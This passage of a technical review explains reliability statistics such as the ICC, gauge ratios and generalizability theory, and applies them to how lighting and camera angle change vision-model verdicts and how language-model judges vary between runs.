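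The objection to AC1 also matters most for hallucinations. A judge could miss all of the few invented statements that human raters found and still have a high AC2. The paper's appendix doesn't help work this out, because the denominator it gives for AC2 is the one for Scott's pi. For unordered categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the correct chance agreement for AC1, which is the sum of π(1 − π) over all the categories, divided by the number of categories minus one.

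### The forms of the ICC

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases. In a reply to readers of *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies*, Wheeler (2011) describes it as the correlation between two measurements of the same item. The ICC has several forms, so a report has to specify which one it uses.

One choice is between consistency and absolute agreement. Suppose examiner A gives five essays 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 marks, and examiner B gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. B is always one mark lower, so the examiners rank the essays identically and the consistency ICC is 1. The absolute-agreement ICC counts B's severity as error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give its formula for *n* cases that *k* raters each score once, where MS stands for mean square:

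ICC = (MS cases − MS error) ÷ (MS cases + (k − 1) × MS error + (k ÷ n) × (MS raters − MS error))

For the essays, the mean squares are 5 for cases, 2.5 for raters and 0 for error. The ICC is 5 ÷ (5 + 0 + 0.4 × 2.5) = 0.83. Consistency is enough if the school wants to give a prize to the best essay. If the pass mark is 4, the school needs absolute agreement, because the essay that A gives a 4 would fail with B.

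The other choice is between the reliability of one rating and that of an average. Averaging over *k* raters divides the error variance by *k*. The weld cameras are an example of how much these choices can change the result, with variance components of 0.91 for parts, 0.02 for stations, 0.02 for the interaction and 0.05 for error.

| Form | Calculation | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| One station, absolute agreement | 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.09) | 0.910 |
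| One station, consistency | 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.07) | 0.929 |
| Mean of three stations, absolute agreement | 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.09 ÷ 3) | 0.968 |
| Mean of three stations, consistency | 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.07 ÷ 3) | 0.975 |

If the factory photographs each weld once at one station, only the first figure describes the reliability it will get. The gap can be much wider for less reliable raters. Li and colleagues report an ICC of 0.944 for a panel of six language models. If that figure is for the panel's average mark, a single model from the panel would have an ICC of only about 0.74.

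### One result in two forms

The absolute-agreement ICC for one rating uses the same variance components as a gauge study. SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure*, the documentation for a statistics program, lists the share of variance due to the parts, which is the ICC, and the share due to measurement, whose square root is the gauge ratio:

gauge ratio = 100 × √(1 − ICC)

For the weld cameras, the ICC is 0.91 and the gauge ratio is 100 × √0.09 = 30%, as before.

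| ICC | Gauge ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 32% |
| 0.91 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 10% |

The gauge ratio is the square root of one minus the ICC, so the same system looks much worse to an engineer using the gauge ratio than to a psychologist using the ICC. An ICC of 0.90, which sounds high, is equivalent to a gauge ratio of 32%, just above the range that AIAG considers possibly acceptable.

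The conversion also works when the "operators" are software settings. *Quantifying force-field and partial-charge uncertainty in high-throughput grand canonical Monte Carlo screening* applies a gauge study to computer simulations of materials that capture carbon dioxide, with the materials as parts and the simulation protocols as operators. In one set of conditions the gauge ratio was 56.1%, so measurement accounted for 31.5% of the variance and the ICC was 0.685.

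The formula doesn't work for the other forms of ICC. For example, using the cameras' consistency ICC of 0.929 would give a gauge ratio of 27%, which is too low because it leaves out the differences between stations.

Since the two statistics are equivalent, the ICC also depends on how much the test cases differ. Li and colleagues compared the average marks of their six models with those of twelve graduate students on a scale from 0 to 5. The two averages differed by about 10% of the scale both for pairs of sentences marked for similarity and for summaries marked for quality, but the ICC was 0.91 for the sentence pairs and 0.58 for the summaries. This is probably because the sentence pairs differed more from one another than the summaries did. An ICC from a mixed set of cases can therefore hide poor results on one kind of case. The models' agreement with each other was 0.944 overall but only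 0.573 on summaries.

Wheeler adds that the ten or fewer parts in a typical gauge study give only a rough estimate of how much the parts vary. That makes the ICC and the gauge ratio uncertain even if the tester has estimated the measurement error well.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory extends the analysis in a gauge study to any number of sources of error. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the cases, raters and occasions in a test as a sample from all those the tester might have used. The analysis aims to estimate how consistent a score would be across the others.

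The work has two stages. In the first, called a G-study (for generalizability), the tester varies each source of variation being studied and estimates a variance component for each source and each interaction. Suppose a school studies how essay marks vary with the examiner and the day. It estimates one component each for essays, examiners and days, one for each of the three pairs, and one for the interaction of all three. The school can't separate the last component from random error unless the same examiner marks the same essay more than once on the same day.

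In the second stage, called a D-study (for decision), the tester uses those components to predict the reliability of other designs. For the weld cameras, the calculation is:

error variance = (0.02 + 0.02) ÷ stations + 0.05 ÷ (stations × photographs at each)

| Stations | Photographs at each | Error variance (mm²) | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.047 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.958 |
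| 2 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.981 |

If the factory wants an ICC of 0.95, it can take seven photographs of each weld at one station or one photograph at each of two stations. If it wants 0.98, no number of photographs at a single station will be enough. When each extra rating comes from a different rater, a shorter formula, due to Spearman and Brown, gives the number of raters needed:

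raters = wanted ICC × (1 − present ICC) ÷ (present ICC × (1 − wanted ICC))

For a wanted ICC of 0.98, this is 0.98 × 0.09 ÷ (0.91 × 0.02) = 4.8, so the factory needs five stations.

As in any gauge study, the components don't include variation from conditions the tester held fixed. If the factory took all 90 photographs in one afternoon, the predicted 0.98 would apply only to that afternoon's conditions.

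## How far do viewpoint and lighting change a vision system's verdict?

A vision system judges a photograph, which depends on the lighting and camera position as well as the object. When researchers gave a skin-cancer classifier several photographs of each mole from one clinic, its verdict changed between photographs for 30% of the moles.

The gauge study of the three weld stations would detect such an effect but not identify its cause, because each station's lamp, lens and clamp counted together as one "operator". The factory has to vary the light and the angle separately to decide whether to buy better lamps or better clamps.

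### How light and angle change the picture

*PiCo* (2026), a paper on inspection by robots, uses a simple model of a photograph in which the brightness of each point is the light falling on the surface multiplied by the share of it that the surface reflects.

Suppose the sound metal in a weld reflects 80% of the light and a crack reflects 40%. Cameras commonly record brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). At a light level of 200, the camera records the metal at 160 and the crack at 80. If the lamp fades to half its strength, the readings fall to 80 and 40. The sound metal is now as dark as the crack was before, so a model that flags dark areas might reject a good weld. A shadow that halves the light on part of the weld can also cause a false rejection, because the drop from 160 to 80 at its edge looks like the edge of a crack.

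Software can often correct for a faded lamp, because the metal is still twice as bright as the crack, but it can't correct for severe overexposure. At a light level of 700, the metal's value would be 560 and the crack's 280, but the camera records both as 255, its maximum, and the crack disappears. *Task-Aware Scanning Parameter Configuration for Robotic Inspection* (Chen, Gorsich and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that no later processing can recover what a laser scanner's sensor never measured.

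Glare depends on the lamp, the surface and the camera. If a shiny part tilts by 5 degrees, the lamp's reflection turns by 10 degrees, which can move a bright spot onto a pore and hide it.

The camera's angle also changes apparent lengths, an effect called foreshortening. A 40 mm weld appears 40 mm long from directly above and 39.8 mm long if the camera is tilted 5 degrees along the weld. If the camera is already tilted 45 degrees, another 5 degrees shortens the apparent length from 28.3 to 25.7 mm. A small mounting error therefore matters much more at stations where the camera already views the weld at a steep tilt.

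Engineers also use these effects deliberately. Aghaei, Bustreo and colleagues (2020), in *Complex-Object Visual Inspection via Multiple Lighting Configurations*, photographed 5,071 defective areas on manufactured objects inside a dark box. They took twelve photographs of each area, using four lamp arrangements with three exposures each. Light from the front suited colour faults and flat marks, while light from the side suited scratches and bumps. One defect they show is visible in all but the two photographs with the strongest front light. People labelling the images could find 99.2% of the defects in at least one of the twelve.

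### Adding lighting and viewpoint to the gauge model

To separate the two influences, the tester replaces the operator in the gauge model with lighting and viewpoint:

Y = mean + part + lighting + viewpoint + part-by-lighting + part-by-viewpoint + error

The lighting term shifts every weld's reading by the same amount, so the factory can correct for it. The part-by-lighting term is an interaction, like the earlier one between part and operator, so no single correction removes it. A full analysis would also include the interaction between lighting and viewpoint, since glare depends on both.

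Suppose the factory has corrected the average shifts, so only the interactions and the random error remain. On a test bench with one lamp and one camera position, the error variance is 0.01 mm². On the production line, daylight comes through a window and parts arrive at slightly different angles.

| Variance (mm²) | Bench | Production line |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Part-by-lighting | held fixed | 0.04 |
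| Part-by-viewpoint | held fixed | 0.04 |
| Error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All measurement error | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Gauge ratio | √(0.01 ÷ 0.92) = 10% | √(0.09 ÷ 1.00) = 30% |

The camera and the model are the same in both columns. AIAG generally accepts a gauge ratio of up to about 10%, so the system does well on the bench but is only marginal on the line. If the upper limit is 46 mm, a weld that is really 45.7 mm long would fail about once in 700 tries on the bench and about once in six on the line.

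The bench study does not reveal the problem. Under one lamp, glare shifts every reading of weld 7 by the same amount, so the analysis treats the shift as part of the weld's length. The study would therefore put the part variance at about 0.99 instead of 0.91. Counting the extra 0.08 as real differences between parts makes the system look slightly better.

On the line, averaging four photographs taken with the same light and angle reduces the gauge ratio only from 30% to 29%. Averaging four photographs, one for each combination of two lamps and two angles, reduces it to 21%.

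A tester could estimate the new terms by photographing 10 welds twice under each combination of three lighting conditions and three angles, for 180 photographs. The conditions should be typical of the line, because comparing only midnight with direct noon sun would exaggerate the effect of lighting. Three lighting conditions are as weak a basis for generalising as three stations were.

### A crossed experiment with 120 conditions

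Cao, Cheng and colleagues ran a much larger experiment of this kind in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025). They put 999 objects on a turntable and photographed each from 12 angles under 10 lighting conditions, producing 119,880 images. Some objects were sound, and others had scratches, holes or bends.

To check which images showed the defect well enough for a model to find it, the researchers first trained a detection model on images with the defects marked, then tested it on images it hadn't seen. It reliably found the defect in only about 75% of the images of defective surfaces. A factory that chose one angle and one lamp at random would often get a photograph in which the model couldn't reliably find the defect.

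Cao and colleagues then used only the images with detectable defects to test five inspection models that learn from defect-free parts alone. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random defective image a worse score than a random defect-free one. Guessing would give 50%. The best model, Dinomaly, scored 81.3%, although its training images included all 120 conditions. It scores 99.6% on MVTec AD, an older test with one view and one light per object.

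Light and angle don't explain that whole difference, because the defects were also smaller than in older tests, and some covered only four pixels of a reduced image. A variance analysis could separate these causes, and the crossed design is well suited to one, but Cao and colleagues report detection scores and leave separating the effects of light and angle to future work.

Their results do show a limit of the gauge model, which assumes that averaging over more conditions always reduces error because errors are as likely to be positive as negative. When Cao and colleagues averaged each object's scores over more images, the gains soon shrank and sometimes reversed. One model's AUROC fell by 0.9 points when they went from 48 images per object to 72. If a scratch shows from only three angles out of twelve, the other nine images all move the average towards "sound". Aghaei and colleagues instead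 kept any defect that the model found in any of the twelve photographs, which gave their highest detection rate but also meant that a false alarm in one photograph counted.

### Road markings

Nobody can control the light outdoors. *Estimating the repeatability and reproducibility of an AI-embedded measuring device* (2025), by researchers at the road builder Colas and Cergy Paris University, examines the inspection of road markings from a moving vehicle. Road authorities rarely do this because the usual equipment is expensive. An ordinary camera with an AI model would be cheaper and could inspect continuously.

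Developers usually judge such a model by its F1-score, which combines the share of real markings it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The Colas researchers object that a good F1-score doesn't guarantee good results on a new road or show how uncertain a measurement is. Suppose a vehicle passes 100 markings twice, and the model misses 10 on each pass with no false detections. Its F1-score is 0.95 on both passes, regardless of which markings it misses. The passes agree completely if it misses the same 10 each time, but disagree about 20 markings if it misses a different 10 on the second pass.

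The researchers therefore propose to estimate repeatability and reproducibility with a method based on ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods. In its basic experiment, several laboratories each measure identical samples several times. For road inspection, a stretch of road could serve as the sample and a vehicle with its own camera as the laboratory. A second pass a few minutes later would test repeatability, while a pass by another vehicle in the evening, when shadows are longer, would test reproducibility.

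Readers should check which definition of reproducibility a report uses. In a gauge study, reproducibility includes only the variance between operators, whereas in ISO 5725 it includes the variance between laboratories plus the repeatability variance. For the three weld stations, the gauge study's reproducibility is √0.04 = 0.20 mm, and the ISO 5725 figure would be √0.09 = 0.30 mm.

FDOT, Florida's transport department, has results from laboratory and road tests of a road-marking system. In static laboratory tests with varied lighting and backgrounds, the standard deviation of the readings stayed below 4% of their average. On drives of up to six miles, the measurements of how well markings reflect headlights were stable and agreed closely with handheld instruments. But ambient light and pavement condition limited two other measurements, the contrast between marking and road and the detection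 of raised markers. Because the laboratory result held on the road for only one of these outputs, a tester needs to study each output separately.

### Patients photographed more than once

Medicine has some of the best data on re-presentation, because clinics often take several photographs of the same patient in one visit. In one example from *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues, 2022), a model scored photographs of the cervix from 0 (normal) to 1 (precancer). It gave scores of 0.01 and 0.98 to two photographs of the same woman taken on the same day. She had precancerous lesions, but anyone who saw only the first score would have read it as a near-certain normal result.

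Models were tested on four medical tasks. The table shows how often a model with two possible verdicts gave different verdicts for images of the same patient.

| Task | Different verdicts | After averaging | Accuracy before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis of the knee | 5% | 2% | 95% |
| Precancer of the cervix | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Breast density | 22% | 19% | 84% |
| Eye disease in premature babies | 31% | 25% | 81% |

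The knee result is probably too favourable. The researchers had only one X-ray of each knee, so they made the second image by flipping the first horizontally, which left the exposure and the angle to the bone unchanged. The eye result, the worst of the four, comes from a model tested on views of the eye that were missing from its training images.

"Averaging" in the table refers to Monte Carlo dropout. The software switches off random parts of the model, records the score, repeats this many times on the same photograph and averages the scores. There was no further gain after about 20 repeats. Lemay and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because training rewards confident scores, so a small change in the image can move a borderline case from one end of the scale to the other. Averaging leaves more borderline cases near the middle. But for models that predicted the severity of the eye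 disease as a number, the rate of disagreement rose from 16% to 47% with averaging.

In *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening*, Ahmed, Befano and colleagues (2023) made repeatability the first test a model had to pass. Using 17,013 photographs of 9,462 women, they trained many models to sort photographs into ordered grades, from normal to precancer. Before comparing accuracy, they calculated quadratic weighted kappa between the grades each model gave to two photographs of the same woman. The median was 0.65 for models trained without dropout and 0.77 for those with Monte Carlo dropout. At this stage they discarded the worst 19% of design choices, including training without dropout.

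The accuracy check came second but was still necessary. Models trained without correction for the large number of healthy women passed the repeatability stage, but the median model in that group classified 41% of the precancers as normal.

Ahmed and colleagues' final model had a kappa of 0.86 between photographs of the same woman. It called one photograph normal and the other precancerous for only 0.69% of women. This figure isn't comparable with the 23% in the earlier study, partly because the model has a middle grade, and a change from normal to that grade doesn't count towards the 0.69%. In addition, about 64% of the women were healthy, and clearly healthy women are less likely to get opposite verdicts.

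Clinics in other countries are likely to have different cameras. *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening* describes a follow-up using photographs that clinics in six countries took with one model of Samsung smartphone. The follow-up again measured, among other things, how often the system gave opposite verdicts on two photographs of the same woman.

The 30% figure for moles comes from Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*. They built classifiers that distinguished melanoma from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists did. One test set included several photographs of each of 79 lesions, taken in the same setting at different angles and magnifications. The main classifier gave inconsistent verdicts on 24 of these lesions. With so few lesions, the true rate could be from about 21% to 41%.

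They also altered the image files by rotating or flipping them and by changing the brightness or contrast. This changed the verdict for 16 of 101 lesions (16%) in the same test set, and the range across test sets was 6.5% to 22%. Most single alterations had a small effect, and the median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was 0.014. But a small change can reverse the verdict when a lesion is close to the threshold, and each lesion was tested with many alterations.

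Altering image files is easy and could serve as a first check, but it seems to understate the problem, since real photographs produced nearly twice the rate of inconsistent verdicts. The comparison is rough because the two groups of lesions weren't identical.

### Newer inspection and robot models

The models in the medical studies are several years old, but more recent inspection models still have trouble with lighting in tests on MVTec AD 2, a 2025 successor to MVTec AD. The dataset has one set of test images under regular light and another of the same scenes under varied light. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one model, MSFlow, scored 51.1% lower at outlining defects under the varied light.

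The effect can also depend on which output the tester examines. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of another inspection model under several kinds of light. Under one, the first version lost 5.1 points at telling defective images from sound ones and 4.3 points at outlining the defects. The second version lost only 1.7 points at telling the images apart but 9.3 at outlining defects. Underexposure harmed both versions, while overexposure made little difference. Severe overexposure destroys information, so these images were presumably not bright enough to hide many defects.

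Changes in position seem harder for current models than changes in lighting. *Kaputt* (2025) tests inspection models and vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on damaged items that vary in type and pose. None scored above 57% AUROC, where guessing would score about 50%, although the models also had few undamaged examples of each item for comparison.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of viewpoint and lighting on the same ten models, which control a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. These models don't give verdicts, but a failed task shows that the change of view affected what the model did. The table gives success rates for four of the models.

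| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Light changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, two cameras | 97% | 60% | 86% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95% | 17% | 68% |
| π0 | 94% | 16% | 80% |
| Nora | 88% | 4% | 31% |

Across all ten models, moving the camera reduced success by an average of 62 points, and changing the light reduced it by 30. Every model lost more from the moved camera. This doesn't prove that viewpoint matters more in a given factory, because a camera movement and a lighting change can't be measured in the same unit. If the camera is fixed to a steel post beside a window, the light may well cause more error.

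A second camera on the robot's wrist, close to the object, may be a practical remedy. In the first two rows, it made the model much less sensitive to both changes. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's images with black frames, three models with a wrist camera still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks.

Newer robot models have the same weakness. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) moves the camera around the robot in steps of 5 degrees, up to 90 degrees either side. GR00T N1.7 succeeded 28% of the time from camera positions it had not been trained on, and a method designed to handle new viewpoints raised this to 38%.

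### Vision-language models and industrial dials

A larger model may keep its ranking of cases when the view changes but still give different scores. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well vision-language models judge a task's progress from a photograph, given pictures of the whole task. Most models, especially small and medium-sized ones, did worse when the photograph and the pictures came from different viewpoints. GPT-5 ordered the stages equally well whether or not the viewpoints matched, but the error in its scores rose from 14.6 to 20.5 when they differed. The difference between keeping the order and keeping the scores is the ICC's distinction between consistency and absolute agreement.

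Reading a dial has a clear right answer, so it suits a gauge study well. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) has 2,442 questions about still images of instruments. On a working machine the needle moves, and Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Motion*, tested whether models could follow it. They made 54 videos of a round dial, a straight scale and a vernier scale, in which the reading rose, fell, or rose and then fell at a controlled speed. A clock in the picture showed the time. A model passed if its average error was at most 5% of the scale and its readings had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones.

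The models tested were GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Only GPT-5.4 passed any tests, in two settings on the straight scale. The models could read the clock almost perfectly, so timing didn't cause the failures. In many videos, a model gave the same reading for several seconds while the needle moved, then jumped to a new one. A tester who looked only at the spread of the readings would have mistaken this for excellent repeatability.

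Fu and colleagues also ran one setting ten times with Gemini 3 Flash. The average error was 14.15%, with a standard deviation of 3.54 points between runs. The model failed all ten times, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the variation is small compared with the margin of failure. That is fair for the pass/fail result, but a standard deviation of 3.54 points is large for a measuring instrument with a permitted error of 5%. The runs all used the same video, shot under stable lighting, so making a new recording in changing light would probably add to the variation.

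### Letting people set the range

A tester who varies the light has to decide how much to vary it. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose using human performance to set the limit. If a change in the image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the machine's. They call the changes that people can cope with the human-tolerated range.

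Researchers asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in images with eight kinds of artificial change, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness. They scored each change from 0 to 1 by how much visual information it removed. A change that people can't see, or that improves the image, scores 0, and one that destroys nearly all the information scores close to 1.

This produces two requirements, that neither a model's accuracy nor the share of its answers that stay the same may fall within the range. For frost, the accuracy requirement applies up to 0.84 on the scale and the consistency requirement up to 0.91. The consistency requirement is useful because a model could correct ten mistakes and make ten new ones without changing its accuracy, a weakness accuracy shares with the F1-score. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers and found failures that other methods had missed.

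The proposal is very appealing where people already do the job well. If inspectors find cracks equally well in dim and bright light, a factory that replaces them with a camera shouldn't have to accept worse results at dusk. The rule also concerns only the model's inputs and outputs, so a certifier doesn't need the vendor's code.

Hu and colleagues' scale covers lighting better than viewpoint. It compares an image with an altered version of the same image, which suits changes such as blur, noise and contrast but not a photograph from another angle, in which every edge has moved. For viewpoint, a tester could ask inspectors to judge parts at steeper and steeper angles and record the angle, in degrees, at which they start to make more mistakes.

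The rule fails when machines detect what people can't see. Aghaei and colleagues mention factories that use X-rays to find car-part defects that are invisible to the naked eye. If inspectors looking at the outside of a part can only guess, they will be right half the time, whether in good light or darkness. Darkness doesn't make them less accurate, so the rule would require a camera to work in darkness too. Limiting the rule to cases where people do well in the original conditions would avoid this absurdity, but it would then set no range for some of the most valuable uses of machine inspection.

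Cervical screening falls between these cases. Ahmed and colleagues describe visual inspection by clinicians as subjective and unreliable. When clinicians' judgments vary that much, only a large study could detect the point at which poor light makes them worse.

It is better to start with the range of conditions that the system will meet in use. The factory can record the light and the position of parts for several weeks, then test the system across that range. Where people can't judge a part, the factory can check the verdict another way, such as by cutting the part open. The range that people can tolerate is then most useful for deciding which failures are inexcusable. If the lighting on the night shift is too poor even for people, the factory might accept that the model fails there and improve the lighting. It should be less forgiving of a model that changes its verdict between two photographs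 that look the same to an inspector.

### Fixing the conditions or certifying a range

A factory can prevent conditions from changing instead of testing a system under many of them. An enclosure keeps out daylight, and a clamp holds the part at one angle. In the weld example, an enclosure alone would remove the part-by-lighting variance and reduce the gauge ratio from 30% to 23%. A clamp alone would lower it by the same amount. Together they would return the ratio to the bench result of 10%.

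*PIAD* (2025) points out that an earlier method for finding defects from any angle works only if the light hardly changes relative to the object, as in a room with controlled lighting.

Fixing the conditions makes the results consistent, but the chosen conditions may still be poor. A scratch that is invisible under the enclosure's lamp will stay invisible however many times the inspection is repeated. The factory should choose the lamp by testing parts with known defects under several lights. If no single light shows every defect, the factory can photograph each part under several fixed lights, as Aghaei and colleagues did.

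Conditions inside an enclosure also drift as lamps age and lenses collect dust. Vision Systems Design recommends confirming measurements from shift to shift and day to day. Many factories do this by regularly running a golden sample, a part with a known correct result, through the system. A different reading means that something in the system has changed.

A single golden sample mainly detects shifts that affect all parts. If the sample is dull, its reading may stay the same while a loose lamp throws glare onto every shiny weld. A small set of dull and shiny parts would be safer, including some that are defective and some close to the pass/fail limit.

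Enclosures aren't possible for road inspection or for a nurse with a smartphone, so those systems need to be tested across a range of viewpoints and lighting. For 100 welds, 200 photographs, two of each weld, would be enough for a simple repeatability check, but photographing each weld once in each of Cao and colleagues' 120 conditions would take 12,000. The tester can save effort by first trying the extremes of light and angle on a few parts, then concentrating on the conditions that change the verdicts.

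The two approaches also work together. A smartphone app could measure the brightness and tilt of each photograph and prompt the user for another if either is outside the tested range. The certificate would then need to cover only the photographs the app accepts. But if the app rejected too many, nurses in poorly lit clinics might be unable to use it, so the tester should report the share of rejected photographs along with the repeatability of the rest.

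## How much do language models' judgments vary on the same case?

A language model can give the same essay different marks on different runs. Differences in the input can't explain this, as they partly can when a vision model scores two slightly different photographs of one patient. When two small OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers 50 times, about 14% of verdicts on average went against the model's own majority verdict for that pair. Another model gave 94 out of 100 texts the same score in all three runs. Much of the gap between these results probably comes from the settings and the choice of cases. Replacing the model usually changes verdicts more than re-running it does.

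### Why the answer changes between runs

A language model builds its text from pieces called tokens. Suppose the next token from a model grading an essay is the mark, with a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5. At a temperature of 1, the software picks according to those probabilities, so two runs disagree 48% of the time. A lower temperature makes the more likely mark even more likely. The probability of a 4 rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% at 0.1, and at zero the software always picks the 4.

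Many language model judges write out their reasons before giving a mark, so one random choice early in the reasons can affect everything after it, including the mark.

A tester can make the random choices repeatable by starting the random-number generator from the same number, called a seed, each time. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling. The probabilities can also differ slightly between runs, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change the result.

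Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s together first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but still round, and a language model does so many sums that small differences can accumulate.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the timing of the many calculations that a processor runs in parallel. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a different explanation. When the company's researchers ran one multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor, the results were identical to the last digit. A server groups requests from many users into batches, and the results changed when the researchers changed the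 batch size, because the software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches. The calculation for a school's essay can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

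Both birthplaces are correct, so the wording can change without changing the verdict. The effect can be much larger when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve. That is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. When the researchers stored numbers with 32 bits instead of the usual 16, the variation almost disappeared.

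*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that these numerical differences also shift the probabilities from which the software samples at temperatures above zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists further causes, including routines that run faster because they don't keep a fixed order of operations.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) nevertheless calls exact repetition "a tractable engineering problem". It describes a system called LLM-42 that enforces identical results only for the requests that need them, so the overhead depends on how many requests do. A vendor could use such a system to offer an exam board repeatable results without slowing down other customers.

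Until vendors do, a customer can't fully meet the metrologist's repeatability conditions, because batch size is an operating condition the customer can't see or control. A tester who sends every repeat at night, when the server is quiet, may find less variation than a school would see on a busy morning.

### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor can also replace the model without changing its name. A user who sees only the marks can't easily tell whether a difference comes from a new model or from run-to-run variation.

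In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had language models estimate how much of what company managers told analysts consisted of specific details, such as names, dates and sums of money. When they replaced Google's model with its September 2026 successor, the correlation between its results and a direct count rose from 0.44 to 0.65. The new version was better at the task, but anyone who compared last year's scores from the old version with this year's from the new one would have mistaken part of the update's effect for a change in the companies.

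A user can often avoid a silent update by requesting a dated version. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the full name of the judge it used, which ends in "20251001", so a later tester knows which version to request. Vendors eventually withdraw old versions, so requesting a dated one only delays the change and makes it visible.

### What temperature zero hides

Suppose a language model assigns a 51% probability to giving one essay a 4 and a 99% probability to giving another essay a 4. At temperature zero, it normally returns a 4 for both on every run. The standard deviation of each essay's scores is then zero, even though a 5 was almost as probable as a 4 for the first essay. At a temperature of 1, repeated runs would show the difference.

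Rounding can also reverse the result in near-ties like the first essay. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model running on one hardware configuration gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that token on. Setting the temperature to zero thus removes most of the variation but may leave an occasional reversal that a short test would miss.

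In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested whether switching off sampling makes a model's judgments less accurate. Three models judged whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the human labels, with consistent and inconsistent summaries weighted equally so that guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
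|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance. That seems too strong, since the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the ordinary spread between runs. The more useful result is that a majority vote of three sampled runs beat the unsampled verdict by 1.4 to 3 points, probably because three runs give some information about which verdict the model is more likely to give and by how much.

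A model's stated confidence may not show how much its judgments vary, though asking for it is probably less work than measuring the variation directly. Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models report a confidence with each score, and about 30% of those confidences were exactly 0.80. When two models were both more confident than usual, their scores agreed slightly less than average. This result is about agreement between models, so confidence could still predict how often a single model gives different judgments on the same case.

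### How often judges contradict themselves

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) has the most repeats per question. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small models that are now well out of date. Each of the 29 questions, on subjects from coding to ethics, had two answers. At a temperature of 1, each judge compared the two answers 50 times to pick the better one, and separately scored each answer from 1 to 10 another 50 times.

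The flip rate is the share of a judge's 50 verdicts on a question that differ from its most common verdict. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but few questions had a rate near the average. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions and had a flip rate above 20% on another eight. The median was only 4%. The highest rate for either judge was 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because a judge could also declare a tie.

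Yagubyan says that about one verdict in seven would change on a second run, but the flip rate measures how often a run departs from the majority verdict. If a judge prefers answer A in 86% of runs, its flip rate is 14%, but two runs disagree 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Averaged over all the questions, two runs must disagree between about 14% and 24% of the time.

For the separate scores, the ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, equivalent to gauge ratios of 65% and 48%. GPT-4.1-mini was therefore more repeatable at scoring, but the two judges had almost the same flip rate when choosing.

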